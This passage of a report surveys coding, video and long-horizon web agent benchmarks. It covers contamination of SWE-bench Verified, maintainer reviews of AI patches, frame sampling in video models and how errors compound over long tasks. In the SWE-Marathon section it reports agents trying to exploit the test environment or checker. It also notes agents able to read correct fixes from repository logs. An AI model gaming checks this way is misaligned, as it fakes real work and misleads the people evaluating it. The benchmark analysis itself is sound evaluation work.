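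About 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, are flawed. If they were all impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and a model that scores 95% must have passed at least 57 of them. Some may have been difficult rather than impossible, since o3 could have solved them occasionally, but OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen the answers.

OpenAI tested three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced the fix or the wording of some tasks from memory. Given a fragment of the Django issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the two missing lines. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put those lines before the step that looks for the username in another field, a mistake that would lock people out.

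In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of this problem. Most models did about as well on issues from before that year as on later ones. The research organisation Epoch AI once judged the error rate in Verified relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Larger changes and private code

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead. The paper points out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro's 1,865 tasks exclude such small edits, and the human fixes average 107 lines in about four files. To discourage AI companies from training on the tasks, the researchers chose public projects with restrictive licences and bought private code from start-ups.

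In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the public tasks, 43.6%. Nine months later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored about 80%.

In 2025, models scored much lower on the start-ups' private code than on the public tasks. GPT-5 fell from 41.8% to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of business software, but the models may also have known the public projects from training. The 80% scores are for public code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, so they may overstate how well the same models would handle a company's private software.

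Agents can also find answers in the test environment. A repository normally includes a log of past changes, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the official SWE-Bench Pro setup so that agents could not read the correct fix from that log.

People added detailed requirements to each task in Pro and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call. This makes the grading fairer, but by design it leaves out the common difficulty of working out what a vague request means. Pro therefore measures how well an agent follows a clear specification.

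### Patches that maintainers would reject

Passing the tests is not enough to get a patch into a real project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so an agent with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

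Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents' adjusted scores were 24 points below their test scores. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

METR does not conclude from this that agents can't produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after comments. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and quality had been improving from one Claude model to the next.

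Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Besides testing whether the code works, FrontierCode checks whether the agent changed only what it needed to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there cannot detect the bug.

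FrontierCode gives a patch a score of zero if it misses any "blocker", a requirement that a maintainer would refuse the patch for not meeting. Otherwise the score depends on how many of the remaining criteria the patch meets. A FrontierCode score of 45% therefore means that at least 45% of the patches had no blocking fault, since no patch can score more than 100%. It doesn't mean that 45% of the patches were acceptable.

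In one task, the agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, so an ordinary test could not have revealed the problem. But if a developer later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the warning would be split between two places. A maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed, though other maintainers might have let it pass.

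When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on its 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. Fable 5 soon raised this to 29.3%. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version, whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 49.1% for that model, which came out in November. It also reports 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark.

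Cognition concludes that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". It bases this partly on its experience with Devin, where models misjudge what users want, overlook unstated limits and fail to anticipate the long-term effects of a change.

### Long projects and programs people look at

Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, shows how quickly a benchmark can stop distinguishing between models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on two versions of it. All seven scored between 81.5% and 92.8% on version 2.1, but their scores ranged from 7.6% to 57.9% on version 4.

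Agents also have trouble with very long projects. The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) took an average of 27 million tokens per attempt, and the best agents of mid-2026 solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent tried to exploit the test environment or the checker instead of doing the work.

Other software has to look right as well as run. SWE-bench barely covers this, since only 2% of its issues contain an image. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), the agent writes a program and operates it on screen in the same task, and automatic tests check the program's code and behaviour.

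Another benchmark, AA-3D, ranks models on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes, using Elo ratings calculated from head-to-head results. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that the top model leads the next by 67 points, which means it would win about 60% of their direct comparisons under the standard Elo formula. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether any model can match a human designer.

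### How people would score

Few coding benchmarks include a measured human score. On SWE-bench, people score 100% by definition, because a task qualified only if the original developer's patch passed the tests. That developer often knew the project well, had no time limit and may have written the tests too. An experienced programmer new to the project would surely do worse. OpenAI considers many of the benchmark's flawed tasks nearly impossible even for the most capable person.

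| Test | Human comparison | Agents' result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Assumed: the original patches pass by definition | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Assumed: Deng and colleagues estimate "hours to days" of work per task | About 80% |
| METR's review | Measured: maintainers approved 68% of 47 human patches | About half of the patches that passed the tests, after adjustment |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Assumed: maintainers set the standard, with no human score | 49.1%, partial credit |
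| FrontierCS 2 | Measured: the performance of researchers' published code | 28 of 48 tasks |
| AA-3D | None: models compete with each other | 1,271 Elo |

FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, makes the most demanding comparison with people. Its creators took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks. The original researchers had the harder job of coming up with the idea, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data. Even so, agents that can outperform experts' published code in five hours are far more capable than the systems of 2024.

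### General models and dedicated coding agents

In September 2026, Cognition released SWE-2, a coding model it built by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already been trained heavily on coding. The table compares both with GPT-6 Astra, a general model.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
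| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 23.9% | 42.8% |

The extra training added four to six points on each benchmark with available figures. This brought SWE-2 close to GPT-6 Astra on the older tests, but GPT-6 Astra, the general model, scored about twice as high on the two newest. SWE-2's main advantage is its price. On FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE, it came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost.

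General models therefore match or beat this dedicated coding model, but that does not settle whether a generalist agent can too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows that the models were tested in coding harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex, Devin and mini-SWE-agent. A generalist agent such as Magentic-One has to program in the same harness it uses for everything else.

A modern generalist multi-agent system would probably do well at software engineering, because mini-SWE-agent shows that a strong model needs little more than a shell. The main risk is that the system's other tools would interfere, a problem that Payne's group at Microsoft has seen. A fair test would run the same model on FrontierCode 2.0 in both a coding harness and a generalist one.

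## Video: what agents miss when they cannot watch

An agent that cannot watch a video may lack the information it needs to answer a question, because much of what a video shows is never put into text. A coding agent, by contrast, can get nearly everything it needs from a command line, because code is text.

Suppose a user asks an agent two GAIA-style questions about online videos. The first is which year a lecturer gives for a comet's discovery, and the second is the largest number of bird species on screen at once in a nature film. A transcript answers the first question but probably not the second, because a narrator may name five species without saying which of them appear together. To answer the second, the agent has to tell the species apart by sight and count them at every moment that might hold the maximum.

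Reading a video's transcript, answering questions about a supplied video, and finding the right video during a web task are three different abilities. Of these, Magentic-One's WebSurfer could only read transcripts.

### From frames to tokens

Language models receive video as still frames. Software picks the frames, usually at regular intervals, and turns each one into tokens. The sound may enter as separate tokens or as a written transcript, and some systems leave it out.

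Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives enough detail to work out the cost. An older version, which *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes, specifies one frame per second, 258 tokens per frame and 32 tokens per second of sound. An hour of video therefore takes

3,600 × (258 + 32) = 1,044,000 tokens

This is slightly more than the million tokens that the model could take in at once.

Gemini 3 uses far fewer tokens. At its low and medium settings, each video frame takes at most 70 tokens, so the frames from an hour of video come to at most 252,000. Sound takes the same number of tokens at every setting, according to Google's *Media resolution*. At the older rate it would add 115,200, for a total of about 367,000. But the system has to shrink high-definition frames to fit them into 70 tokens, according to a reply on Google's developer forum in *Best practices for video pre-processing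 (resolution) with media_resolution parameter in Gemini 3.0*. This may erase details such as a distant bird or a small caption.

Sampling also leaves gaps between frames. Suppose the software takes a frame every *D* seconds, and an event lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *D*. If the event is equally likely to start at any point between two frames, a frame catches it only when it starts in the last *d* seconds before the next frame. The probability is therefore

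*d* / *D*

At one frame per second, a bird that crosses the screen in 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame. The odds get worse when a system limits the total number of frames. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 frames from each video. The videos last 10.4 minutes on average, so the frames were about 12.5 seconds apart. A caption that stays on screen for three seconds would have a 24% chance of appearing in one of them.

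The formula covers only whether a frame shows the event, and the model may still misread that frame. An event shorter than *D* never appears in two frames, so the model usually can't determine which way something moved.

Google warned developers that fast action might get lost at one frame per second and suggested slowing such clips down. It now also offers an "agentic" mode. According to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, the model can move around the timeline and load only the transcript, frames and sound it needs. PPC Land's *google cuts gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88* reports that the model can also resample chosen moments at a higher frame rate. This helps if the model has some cue about where to look. If the first pass misses the bird and the narrator never mentions it, the model may have no cue to return to that moment.

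### Tutorials that made agents worse

*VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests of whether web agents could use video. The team recorded 74 tutorials, almost four hours in total, on how to do things on the sites from WebArena and its companion VisualWebArena, which has more tasks involving images. They made 2,021 tasks of two kinds from the tutorials.

In 400 of the tasks, the agent needs a fact from the video. One task is to open the first red vehicle listing that appears in a recording of a classified-ads site. The researchers also asked the agent a question about the video, such as what that listing was called, to find out whether an agent that failed a task had misunderstood the video or mishandled the website.

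On these 400 tasks, the best agent succeeded 13.3% of the time and people 73.9%. That agent ran on GPT-4o and worked on the website with only a written summary of the video, which GPT-4o had produced from 60 frames and a transcript. GPT-4o agents that received frames directly answered more of the questions about the video correctly, up to 45.8%, but completed at most 11.0% of the tasks. People answered 79.3% of the questions correctly and completed nearly as large a share of the tasks. The agents often extracted the right fact but then clicked on the wrong thing or planned badly, so poor understanding of the video explains only part of their failure.

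Speech was also easier than pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received whole videos with their sound, correctly answered 67.9% of the questions that depended on listening and 34.0% of those that depended on looking.

The other 1,621 tasks tested whether a tutorial helps with a similar job. People did better with the tutorial and needed fewer steps, but GPT-4o did worse with it.

| | WebArena, no tutorial | WebArena, tutorial | VisualWebArena, no tutorial | VisualWebArena, tutorial |
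|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6% | 93.1% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o with a summary of the tutorial | 14.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o with frames from the tutorial | 14.9% | 9.9% | 19.8% | 9.5% |

When given a video tutorial, the agent sometimes named the button to click instead of giving its number, or wrote several actions when the harness accepted only one. Jang and colleagues think the video distracted the model from its instructions. A harness that tolerated these errors might have prevented some of the failures.

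The human figures come from three of the researchers, who attempted 74 of the tutorial tasks and a sample of the others. They knew the benchmark well, though none attempted tasks they had written. The agents belong to the same generation as Magentic-One, so their scores describe agents from 2024, not current ones.

### People and models on the same videos

The original Video-MME has 2,700 questions on 900 videos that run from 11 seconds to an hour (*VideoMM*, 2026). It no longer separates the best models, whose accuracy *VideoGAIA* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 90%.

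Video-MME-v2, the harder successor to Video-MME from the same team, came out in April 2026. It has 800 videos, most of them from 2025 or later so that models are less likely to have trained on them. Each video comes with four related questions, and each question has eight possible answers. The benchmark excludes questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone.

Plain accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The team prefers a group score, which rewards a model for getting related questions right together. In some groups, the four questions test one skill in different ways. A model with *N* correct answers earns (*N*/4)² of the credit, so two correct answers earn 25%. In the other groups, the questions form a chain of reasoning, and correct answers after the first mistake don't count.

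| | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro without sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 94.9% | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| Group score | 90.7 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Group score, collecting visual information | 94.8 | 64.0 | 43.2 |
| Group score, following events over time | 91.1 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
| Group score, complex reasoning | 87.9 | 40.6 | 30.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, trailed people by 29 points in plain accuracy. The test involved no web search or clicking, so the gap must come from how well the model understood the video or from the frames it received.

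The measured gap between models and people is probably somewhat too large, for two reasons. The team tested draft questions on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised the ones that were too easy to guess. The human score also came from reviewers who had helped check and correct the questions. Google has since released Gemini 4, which may do better.

The team argues that models reason badly about videos partly because they have already misread the picture or the order of events. That is plausible, but the drop in scores from one level to the next doesn't prove it, because the higher levels would be harder even for a model that perceived everything correctly.

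Nearly all of these videos are under 20 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about films or day-long recordings. Among other benchmarks, LongVideoBench includes videos of up to an hour, and LVBench is meant for recordings of several hours.

### Mistakes in still pictures

Models sometimes misread still images too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The two most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

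That percentage depends on the choice of questions. Of these, 58% come with images, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. A language model assigned the causes, though a second one produced almost the same figure, 72%.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, from which the researchers had made the variants. But in the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and algorithmic puzzles, and models did the reverse. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

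Models are also less dependable with pictures. Kelly and colleagues wrote a set of four versions of each question and calculated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 90.2% of the sets, Gemini 4 Carbon for 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62.4%.

Extra reasoning did little to help with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on this measure rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. A model can check a sum by working through it again, but if it has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the same mistake. Video-MME found something similar with video. Reasoning modes generally helped models more when they had subtitles, and made some models worse when they didn't.

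*Humanity's First Exam* contains no video, so it tests only one part of the bird question: counting the species in a single frame. A model needs this skill to answer the question, but it must also receive the right frame and compare it with many others. Overcounting in a single frame could make the maximum wrong. A model that reads each frame correctly 98% of the time would read 20 frames in a row correctly only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) if its errors were independent. Errors on similar frames are probably related, so the true figure could be higher.

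*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, includes some on visual tracking. It also found consistent weaknesses in models.

### Finding the right video

A person who wants to know what happened in a match can search for the highlights, open a likely clip and skip to the right moment. Two benchmarks test whether agents can do this kind of work.

VideoGAIA, which Zhang and colleagues named after the assistant benchmark, gives agents a video, but they must find part of the answer elsewhere on the web. An agent might have to recognise a building in a clip and then look up a fact about it. All 20 models ran in the same simple harness, with tools for searching the web, reading pages and inspecting a chosen part of the video. They started with 20 frames from the whole clip and could request up to 20 more at a time, but received no sound.

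The best model, Seed2.0-Pro, answered 58.3% of the 271 questions correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 53.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.9%. The clips average only 35 seconds, so length can't be the main difficulty. The questions are hard partly because Zhang and colleagues removed every question that any of three leading models could answer without tools.

*Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) made the agent find the video as well. Its benchmark, Video-BrowseComp, has 660 questions, of which 450 use a fixed collection of about 12,000 videos. The questions describe what a video shows, but the search engine covers only titles, descriptions, channel names and tags. A basic keyword search using the unchanged questions put a correct video among its first ten results only 7.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 29.9% by rewriting the questions as search terms.

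An ordinary agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.8% of the questions. The same model answered 82.7% when it was given the correct videos, so finding the video was a much bigger obstacle than understanding it.

Liang and colleagues built a harness, also called Video-Browser, to narrow this gap. It consults examples of successful searches, previews each result as a grid of small frames, and closely examines only the most promising videos. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 45.1%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained more, rising from 11.6% to 27.3%. This fits the Big Model camp's prediction that harnesses matter less as models improve, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

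Searching for videos on the open web might be easier or harder for an agent than searching the test collection, because the researchers used keyword search as a stand-in for real video sites' search functions and deliberately added misleading videos. Their results and the VideoGAIA leaderboard compare only machines, so neither shows how far agents trail people.

### Whether a video tool is enough

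Giving agents a way to inspect videos has not closed most of the gap with people, which suggests that missing tools aren't the main problem. On VideoGAIA, every model had the same tools, including one for inspecting videos, and the same instructions. Scores ranged from 34.7% to 58.3%, so the choice of model clearly matters. But the tasks also involve web research, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine how many failures came from misreading the video.

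A tool that supplies only a transcript would fall short. When Liang and colleagues removed the pictures from Video-Browser, its score with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 27.3% to 9.8%. Removing the transcripts instead reduced it to 19.8%. They had written the questions to require visual evidence, so the loss would be smaller in everyday use, where many questions resemble the one about the comet.

Sampling more frames helps some models but not others. On Video-MME-v2, the largest Qwen3.5 model's group score rose from 30.6 to 39.1 when it received up to 512 frames instead of 64, while the smaller Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 26.7 to 25.1. *FrameRouter* (2026) points out that a fixed number of frames is a poor fit because one question may concern the whole story and another a detail on a screen.

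The evidence suggests that agents fall short on video because of both their tools and the models' perception. Agents need a video tool, and on the open web its search function is currently the weakest part. Once an agent has the right video, the model's perception is increasingly the limit, at least for questions that involve counting, positions or events over time. More reasoning is unlikely to fix that, but better visual training might, since GPT-6.2 Astra is already much more dependable with still pictures than its rivals.

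### Which agents can take in video

Gemini models accept video files directly, according to Google Cloud's *Video understanding*. The limits vary by model, and one entry in the page's list allows only 10 seconds of video. Developers can also give Gemini the address of a YouTube video, so an agent built on it does not need to download the file first.

Other models can work from frames that the harness extracts, as GPT-5 did on Video-MME-v2 and the Claude models did on VideoGAIA. The harness then has to transcribe the sound separately, or the agent goes without it. VideoSurfer, the worker Microsoft added to Magentic-One, takes this approach, but it needs a local file, so another part of the system has to obtain the video.

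An agent may be unable to watch video even if its underlying model can process it. Fara-7B, Microsoft's small browsing model, works from screenshots, so it would capture only one still image of a playing video per step. At five seconds per step, it would have a 20% chance of capturing an event that lasts one second. The delay between screenshots also causes trouble with moving parts of ordinary software, such as the drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0.

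## Long sequences of web actions: whether errors add up

WebArena stopped each run after 30 steps. Newer tests allow 100 or more, and agents complete far fewer of the long tasks than of the short ones. A common explanation, that every step carries a small risk of error and the risks add up, is partly right, but researchers have found a different pattern of failures from the one it predicts.

### The arithmetic of small errors

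Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability of completing a task of *n* steps is then

*p*ⁿ

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors. A step ruins the task only if it goes wrong and the agent misses the error, so the probability of success becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

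The table gives the results for an agent that is right 99% of the time.

| Steps | No repairs | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps as much as making only a tenth as many in the first place. But each repair takes extra steps, and an agent with a step limit may run out of them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the first formula around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

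ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, the length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, thus makes the tasks an agent can complete half the time ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can seem to slow on short tests even while the length of task that models can handle grows exponentially.

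### What the formula leaves out

Many errors do no harm. An agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back. On the GAIA question about presidents' birthplaces, it could miss a town in the middle of the country and still give the right answer. The formula therefore underestimates how often agents succeed at tasks like these.

Other errors lead to more errors. If an agent copies a price wrongly into its notes, every comparison that uses the price may be wrong. An agent that has misunderstood a site's menus will keep misunderstanding them. In these cases the formula overestimates the chance of success, because the risk of error grows during the task.

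Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make the risk of failure per step appear to fall with length even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 95% in the other half. It will complete 59% of 30-step tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that figure would imply a success rate below 1% at 318 steps. The true rate would be 36%, because the agent would still complete most of the easy tasks.

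### What METR's time horizons reveal

METR has the most data on how success changes with task length, although its tasks mostly involve software rather than websites. It fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took on each task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

METR found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the risk per minute were constant throughout a task, each doubling would mean that this risk had halved. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

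The horizon estimated for any one model is much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for such uncertainty. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to recruit stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no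 data to check.

Gus Hamilton's reply to Ord's half-life analysis, which had assumed a constant risk of failure per minute, added a number, *k*, that lets the risk change. For an agent with a time horizon *h*, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)ᵏ

The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for agents, with little change between older and newer models, and that the figure for people is about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same time horizon.

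| Task length | Constant risk | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The assumption of constant risk is therefore a poor guide to very long tasks. Agents do better on these than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. If the risk were constant, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to nine minutes, compared with only about 30 seconds on Hamilton's curve. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord considers estimates at 99% reliability deeply uncertain.

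Neither analysis tracks when agents failed during a run, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the fall.

A re-analysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 models is harder to reconcile with steadily accumulating errors. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for the models. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did rise with length.

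Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR-style horizons with records of work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to agents. The OpenAI records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

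Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Its size is doubtful, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability, and staff may have given the agents some tasks that nobody could have done. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a task's length in minutes is a poor predictor of whether an agent can complete it.

### Adding numbers for hundreds of turns

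Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which only the length of the task changed. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

The first tests used models that answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, though, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was wrong in more than half of its runs. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. The models made more errors per turn as the runs went on.

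The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the models' own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were less affected by the length of the conversation but no less affected by past mistakes.

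Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering each turn. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their training rewarded success rather than predicting likely continuations. The test also deleted their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn fresh.

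Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When models reasoned, the most numbers they could add with 80% accuracy was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. According to the formula, GPT-5's accuracy per addition was about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.8%, a difference too small to show up in a short test.

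These results show that a model that can do every step of a task can still fail just because the task is long. The reasoning models of 2025 had largely overcome this weakness, at least in a task this simple. Web tasks differ from keeping a running total, which has one correct value that the models had no chance to go back and correct. Web agents can often undo a mistake, but they have many more ways to make one.

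### Long tasks on copied and live websites

*WebChoreArena* sets longer tasks on the same websites as WebArena. Of its 532 tasks, 65 require more than one site. Some tasks require the agent to collect a large amount of information from a page, some to calculate with what it has seen, and some to recall a fact several pages later. A fourth group involves unusual controls.

*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) points out that WebArena and WebChoreArena share the same sites and actions, so agents' scores are directly comparable. If an agent does worse on WebChoreArena, unfamiliar websites can't be the reason, but the cause could be the greater length of the chores or the extra memory and arithmetic they demand.

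*Odysseys* is an April 2026 benchmark of 200 long tasks on the live web. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in the United States and Britain to label parts of their own browsing history. They kept 696 of the resulting "journeys", such as a search for a recipe, and had GPT-5.4 join related ones into longer tasks. They also wrote some tasks by hand and generated others from those examples.

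The requests average 272 words. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, accommodation and places to eat.

The tasks have six requirements on average, and a language model checks each requirement separately against the screenshots of the run. On 120 runs that people had also judged, the model's verdict on whether the agent had met every requirement matched theirs 93% of the time. A judge that gave a single verdict on the whole run matched them only 75% of the time. The best agent scored 44.5% when requirements were checked separately and 37.0% under the single-verdict judge.

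The table shows the share of tasks in which agents met every requirement within 100 steps.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

Opus 4.6 took an average of 81 steps and GPT-5.4 took 64. Opus took one action per step, while GPT-5.4 averaged two and sometimes queued up to 24, so a limit of 100 steps was looser for GPT-5.4. A full 100-step run with Opus took about half an hour and cost about $2.50.

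The comparison covers only models, so the gap with people is unknown. Many of the tasks draw on real browsing, but GPT-5.4 combined it into longer requests that perhaps nobody has carried out in full. The newest models would probably score higher than these, which date from early 2026.

Many of Opus 4.6's failures were unfinished tasks. It reached the step limit in 39% of its runs, and runs that met only some of the requirements averaged 97 steps. In six of the 12 runs that scored zero, it kept gathering information and never produced the document the user had asked for. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, Opus completed many more tasks, but Qwen3.5 did not benefit.

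In four of the seven runs in which it scored zero, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan and then stopped after a few steps. Neither model earned any credit on tasks that required visiting 10 to 30 places, because both got stuck on the first stage, such as collecting game schedules.

Long runs can also succeed. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find exactly ten New York surgeons who perform certain knee operations, enter five details about each in a spreadsheet, leave every surgeon's page open in its own tab, and summarise which hospitals appeared most often. It met all the requirements in 93 steps. It wrote a short piece of code to paste the whole table at once instead of filling in about 50 cells one by one. Shortcuts like this leave fewer steps in which to make an error.

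### Loops, lost requirements and full context windows

The formula treats every step as a new chance to succeed, so it doesn't fit an agent stuck in a loop, repeating an action that has already failed. Such loops were the most common problem in both Magentic-One's logs and the July 2026 audit.

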